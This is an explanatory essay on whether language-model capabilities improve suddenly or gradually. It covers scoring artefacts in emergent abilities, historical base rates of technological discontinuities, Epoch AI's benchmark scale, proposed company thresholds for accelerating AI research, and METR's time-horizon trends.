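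Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that researchers had often created the jump by the way they marked the answers. A flight request shows how. The user wants to go from Pittsburgh to Baltimore on Friday morning, and four invented systems, each slightly better than the last, fill in the slots:

| System | From | To | Day | Time | Slots right | Whole request right |
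|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pittsburgh | Boston | Thursday | evening | 25% | 0% |
| B | Pittsburgh | Baltimore | Thursday | evening | 50% | 0% |
| C | Pittsburgh | Baltimore | Friday | evening | 75% | 0% |
| D | Pittsburgh | Baltimore | Friday | morning | 100% | 100% |

Both columns score the same outputs. The systems improve steadily when marked slot by slot, but show no progress when marked on whole requests until D suddenly succeeds.

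Schaeffer and colleagues did this with real outputs from GPT-3 models that had to add four-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones. When they required every digit to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted wrong digits in the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, the two scores are roughly:

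chance of a perfect answer = p^L

expected number of wrong digits = L × (1 − p)

The formula for a perfect answer is the same as for a chain of steps, with digits in place of turns.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so look as if it can't do the task at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. They also examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench. More than 92% involved one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. That percentage would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules anyway, but the team also produced a jump deliberately. They took image-processing networks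 that improved smoothly and made an "ability" seem to appear suddenly by counting an image as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

The reply doesn't explain every case, and Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have emergent abilities. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to a test of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. There, even the model's loss, which gives credit for small improvements, has a sharp bend. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists this test and three others, including French–English translation, as cases where scores that give partial credit still jumped.

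#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chance may account for some of the remaining jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points, then tested them on longer sums than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, depending on whether they had learned the general method. The groups remained distinct under a measure that gave credit for small improvements, so the scoring did not cause the split.

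Above a minimum size, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. A chart with one model per size could still show a sudden jump if one training run happened to fail and the next happened to succeed. When the team partly reset and retrained a small language model 80 times, the results again split into successes and failures, though nobody has repeated the experiment by training the largest models from scratch.

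*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores rose predictably with better text prediction on only 18 of them. Of the other 28, some had noisy scores or no trend, and on others the better predictors did worse, so the lack of a predictable rise doesn't imply a sudden jump. A smooth perplexity curve is therefore a poor guide to any one ability.

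Wei had objected that nobody could use a smooth measure of small models to forecast when a large one would start getting exact answers. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) now makes such forecasts for some tests. Small models scored almost zero on a set of mathematics word problems, which left no trend to extend, so the researchers gave them hints of adjustable strength. In one version, a stronger model that could see the worked solution influenced each word of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers then forecast a large model's score without hints, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while the usual method, applied to the same small models, was 13 points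 too low.

Forecasts based on one generation of models can also be accurate for the next. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used earlier models to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. The estimates remained accurate for later models on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best attainable score kept rising.

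These results make many jumps less mysterious than they looked in 2022. But both methods require an existing test, and the hints usually require worked solutions too. Researchers can't use either method to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, which was a large part of Gwern's complaint about perplexity.

### Gradual causes and sudden benefits

A sudden gain on a whole task can be real even when performance on its parts improves smoothly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Someone who needs to get over the hurdle cares about the chance of clearing it. That chance goes from almost nothing to near certainty in a short time, although the athlete jumps only a little higher with each week of training.

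Wei makes the same point about sums. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is closer to the answer than −2.591, but neither is useful. Similarly, System C gets three of the four slots right but books an evening flight, so the traveller to Baltimore misses the morning meeting. To the traveller, the step from C to D matters more than all the earlier progress, even though it is no larger than the step from B to C.

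Partial credit is more useful to a developer because it shows whether a system is getting closer to working. But the developer can use it to predict a sudden gain only by knowing beforehand which parts to measure and how good each must be. That is easy for a flight request with four slots. For many harder tasks, Windows on Theory points out, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until a system has already done it.

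## What past continuity can show about a new breakthrough claim

When a company announces a breakthrough in language AI, people who know the field's history often answer that progress has nearly always been gradual. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. On measures that researchers tracked for years, language technology, like most technology, improved gradually.
2. The new system continues the same history.
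3. It is therefore unlikely to be far ahead of the trend.
4. An unlikely claim needs strong evidence.

The conclusion is that people should doubt the breakthrough until such evidence appears.

The fourth step is sound, but strong evidence can be easy to get. Suppose one in 70 new records is a real jump, and a certain score on a fair, unseen test is 100 times more likely if the jump is real than if it isn't. That score raises the odds of a real jump from 1:69 to 100:69, or from a probability of 1.4% to 59%. A press release hardly changes the odds, because companies write enthusiastic press releases about ordinary products too. The argument therefore justifies ignoring announcements without measurements, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a measured result.

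A trend supports predictions only about what it measures, so a new system can fit every old trend and still do something that nobody was measuring. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015. But they could not have used the chart to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

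### The AI Impacts study

The best-known evidence for the first step is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in April 2020. It covers 38 trends (37 in Grace's summary) in areas from bridge building to chess programs. Ten events put some measure clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier trend:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
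|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
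| George Washington Bridge | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | power for their weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest working temperature | 140 |

Five more events caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from the calculated trend by at least 10 years, but the trend was too unclear for the departures to mean much.

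The researchers looked for jumps by collecting likely examples from memory, online searches and other people's suggestions, then choosing measures for which they could find data. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, and they are not an estimate for technology in general.

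The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of examples. In two series on the size of Royal Navy warships, the group found eleven jumps of more than ten years in one and six in the other when it used straight or exponential trends, but none when it fitted a steeper curve to the same data. Land-speed records had no jumps against a single straight line, but four when the group divided the record into several lines.

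In the study, clear jumps of more than a century's progress occurred on average 0.001 times per year in each trend and made up 1.4% of new data points. The rate per data point is probably the better guide to a new release, because the yearly rate includes long stretches of ancient history with little data.

Even that rate is weak evidence about language AI, because none of the trends measured language. Only two measured AI, image recognition and chess, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The image-recognition trend, however, was based on only two years of earlier results.

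A jump of a century may also be impossible on the measures that language researchers use. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell by 9.3% a year from 2014 to 2018. At that rate, going from the best score before GPT-3, 31.3, to a perfect 1 would have taken about 35 years (ln(31.3) ÷ −ln(0.907)), so even a model that predicted every word with certainty would not have counted as a "large" jump. Clear jumps of at least ten years, which AI Impacts found in 16 of its 38 trends, are a more useful comparison. A ten-year jump would have lowered perplexity from 31.3 to about 12, well below GPT-3's 20.5.

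### Sempere's estimate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid picking technologies for their sudden progress, so he took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about it. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the 50 technologies.

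Sempere then assumed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives four in 50 technologies, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, clear jump. The first jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1% chance a year for technologies that have one. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a 0.1% chance a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

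This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement is weak evidence, because Sempere assumed the one-third figure and most of the judgements came from reading encyclopedia articles. A researcher from AI Impacts also noted that some of the categories, such as robotics, were very broad. A broad category is likely to contain a jump even if jumps are rare. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a jump to about 30%, and the yearly chance to 2% if AI is a technology that jumps, but said he had no principled way of choosing these numbers.

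Participants in a discussion of the estimate also asked whether a sudden rise in spending could cause a jump. One imagined a secret American project that had cost a trillion dollars, when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. Computing for AI was then growing so fast that a project 10,000 times larger would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. When a trend is this steep, even an astonishing event may put progress less than ten years ahead of it.

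### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The base rates don't show whether smooth trends can predict anything that people care about. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed mainly about this in the 2021 debate to which Barnett and Gwern contributed. Christiano expected AI's effects to grow fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky expected important breaks and thought smooth curves would be little help in predicting when they would come.

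Yudkowsky accused gradualists of a misleading argument. They point to smooth progress on a measure such as perplexity, then ask everyone to expect the abilities that matter to arrive gradually too, though in his view those abilities arrive abruptly. He compared this to extending a chart of human brain size to predict when people would land on the moon.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who had correctly forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would offer computing power plausibly equal to a human brain's by around 2010. The forecast was impressive, but nobody knew how to use it to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky accepted that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets, and had seen where on the smooth curves the jumps fell, might have been able to predict every jump from the curves, but people on Earth have only one history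 to learn from.

Christiano replied that he was happy to use gradual trends to predict the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, and its scores on any existing benchmark. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose others. Christiano doubted that someone who couldn't predict any of these quantities, or suggest a better one, had much basis for expecting a jump. He also rejected the idea that gradualists looked only at perplexity, since researchers usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about. He didn't think trends last forever, and he expected GPT-3's to bend eventually because some of the text a model has to predict is inherently unpredictable.

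Yudkowsky admitted that he had trouble turning his view into bets. After GPT-3 appeared, people could say that a language model had become useful without retraining, but choosing that milestone beforehand would have been much harder. He asked in return whether gradualists could predict the milestones and headlines of the next five years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on one milestone, an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by about two to one, so someone who had found both views equally likely should now give his a probability of about two-thirds. The result also doesn't show whether progress jumped or was steady but faster than Christiano expected.

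Christiano had the better argument about method, because a prediction of a jump without a measure or a date can't be proven wrong. But Yudkowsky was right that smooth progress on average doesn't guarantee smooth progress in a particular ability.

### Testing for a change of pace

Since that debate, researchers have developed ways to check for an acceleration as it happens. The hard part is putting different tests on a common scale, as the successive database tests showed.

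Epoch AI's method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe, gives every model a capability and every test a difficulty. It assumes that:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Here is an invented example with a slope of 2:

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 1) | Hard test (difficulty 3) |
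|---|---|---|
| Old (capability 1) | 50% | not tested |
| Middle (capability 2) | 88% | 12% |
| New (capability 3) | not tested | 50% |

An old model and a new model may both score 50%, but on different tests. If a third model has taken both tests, its scores show how much harder the new model's test is, so all three models can be placed on one scale. Ho and colleagues built such a scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

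The software looks for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at whichever date best fits the data. It reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noisier scores delayed detection far more than a smaller acceleration did.

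The test also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the pace really doubled in one period out of ten and the test always detected it, 100 periods would produce ten true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation. On the real scores, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the twofold increase they were looking for.

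#### A threshold for AI companies

AI companies could use a similar calculation to decide when to take more precautions. Three already have thresholds for AI that speeds up its own development, but they word them differently. Anthropic's refers to progress at double the expected rate, substantially because of automated research. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's refers to a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

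*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal pace for "several months", and Anthropic's is twice the normal pace for a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds put a company a year ahead of its trend, because OpenAI's amounts to 15 months of progress in three and Anthropic's to 24 months in 12.

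Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's scale, Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 some 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Anthropic's earlier models had improved by 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of five times. Mythos was still about seven months ahead of the old trend.

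The rule compares new models with a fixed past period. If the baseline kept moving, a continuous acceleration would raise it too, and the rule might never trigger. The rule can't show why progress sped up, since more computing power would have the same effect as automated research. It also reacts late, because the model that triggers it has not yet had time to help build the next one.

METR later investigated the cause inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, a problem that also affects OpenAI's 2026 loss figures. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's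 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Unpublished models also affect whether the data show a jump or an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos and no change of pace afterwards. The internal models rule that out. The post also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its trend. That is close to the one-year lead, even though its progress is far below five times the normal pace.

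### Exponential or S-shaped: METR's time horizons

METR's measure avoids the 100% ceiling of test scores. The group pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's own working time, which is usually shorter than a person's.

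A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that take a person two hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore treats the whole curve, which gives the chance of success at each task length, as a more complete summary than the horizon, which is its midpoint.

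Estimates of the growth rate have risen:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, all models | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave the first estimate and already suggested a possible acceleration in 2024. METR (2026) published the two January estimates, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave the last in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Growth is exponential as long as the doubling time stays constant.

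#### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data fitted an S-shaped curve, in which growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off. Their best fit put the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

METR had rejected S-curves because the early part of one looks so much like an exponential. Suppose that one curve doubles every period without limit, while another starts at the same rate but can never exceed 100:

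| Periods | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |

After three periods, the curves differ by about 6%, far less than the uncertainty in a typical time horizon, so those points alone are consistent with almost any ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also argued from theory, treating a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and training in reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Under this assumption, as in Gwern's account of progress, growth can look exponential until the last technology levels off. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

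Later results count heavily against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, so a curve passing near GPT-5's horizon would level off at about four and a half hours. The fit left out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had already added in December 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

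The two-part version has also fit the data poorly so far. By the time an S-curve reaches its inflection point, its percentage growth has fallen to half the initial rate. If reasoning was the last source of growth and passed that point in June 2026, the doubling time should have been getting longer. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, which is about the rate *METR Time Horizons* had calculated from the January data. That post also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not yet appeared.

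Ge and colleagues could reply that a third technology has arrived, but if we count a new S-curve whenever progress fails to level off, no result could refute the theory. Their warning about what happens if new techniques stop arriving still applies.

#### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more able people.

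Comparisons between different sets of tasks are especially risky. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, and the November figure was 27 hours. The two figures can't establish a trend, because the February estimate was very uncertain and the November figure comes from new, harder tasks. The rise is little more than one doubling in nine months, but that isn't reliable evidence of a sharp slowdown.

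A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that software can score them automatically, they involve no cooperation with others, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In the November update, METR tried some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

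*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents' time horizon on this work, meaning the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably around three hours or less. That is about a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours.

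But progress on real work was also fast. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At these low success rates, the length of task they could complete had roughly doubled or more in seven months. The critics are right about the agents' level of ability, but these figures don't show that this ability has stopped growing quickly.

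### Mistakes on both sides

People who announce breakthroughs often don't know what came before. AI Impacts' data on cotton processing include two machines, from 1747 and 1788, that appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, most likely because nobody has good records of earlier machines. Sphinx is known as the first speaker-independent recogniser for a similar reason. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and treat any predecessor as proof that nothing much happened. Telegraphs already worked on land before the Atlantic cable of 1858, but the cable was still an enormous advance for anyone with an urgent message to send across the ocean.

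Choosing the measure after an event can make the event look large or small. AI Impacts measured the telegraph by the time it took to send 140 characters. The first cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree means the same rise in temperature. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, but nobody knows whether it is twice as hard. Claims of sudden or smooth progress both depend on the chosen scale, and they are more convincing if the scale was chosen before the result.

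Both sides also assume too readily that they know how long a trend will last. In the 1860s, the best-fitting curve for the size of British warships projected infinitely large ships within the decade. Instead, about 40 years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. AI forecasters have more often underestimated progress, but they can also give up on a trend too soon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, the forecast looked far too low. But in November METR measured 27 hours, which was close to the forecast, though on different tasks.

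Gradual progress can still be fast and harmful. Time horizons that grow smoothly by a factor of ten each year grow a thousandfold in three years. One critic of Sempere's project compared this with the coronavirus, whose case numbers also followed a smooth line but surprised most people and governments. The proposed threshold for AI companies reflects the same concern. It would be triggered by a lead of one year, whereas AI Impacts requires ten years before it calls a jump substantial.
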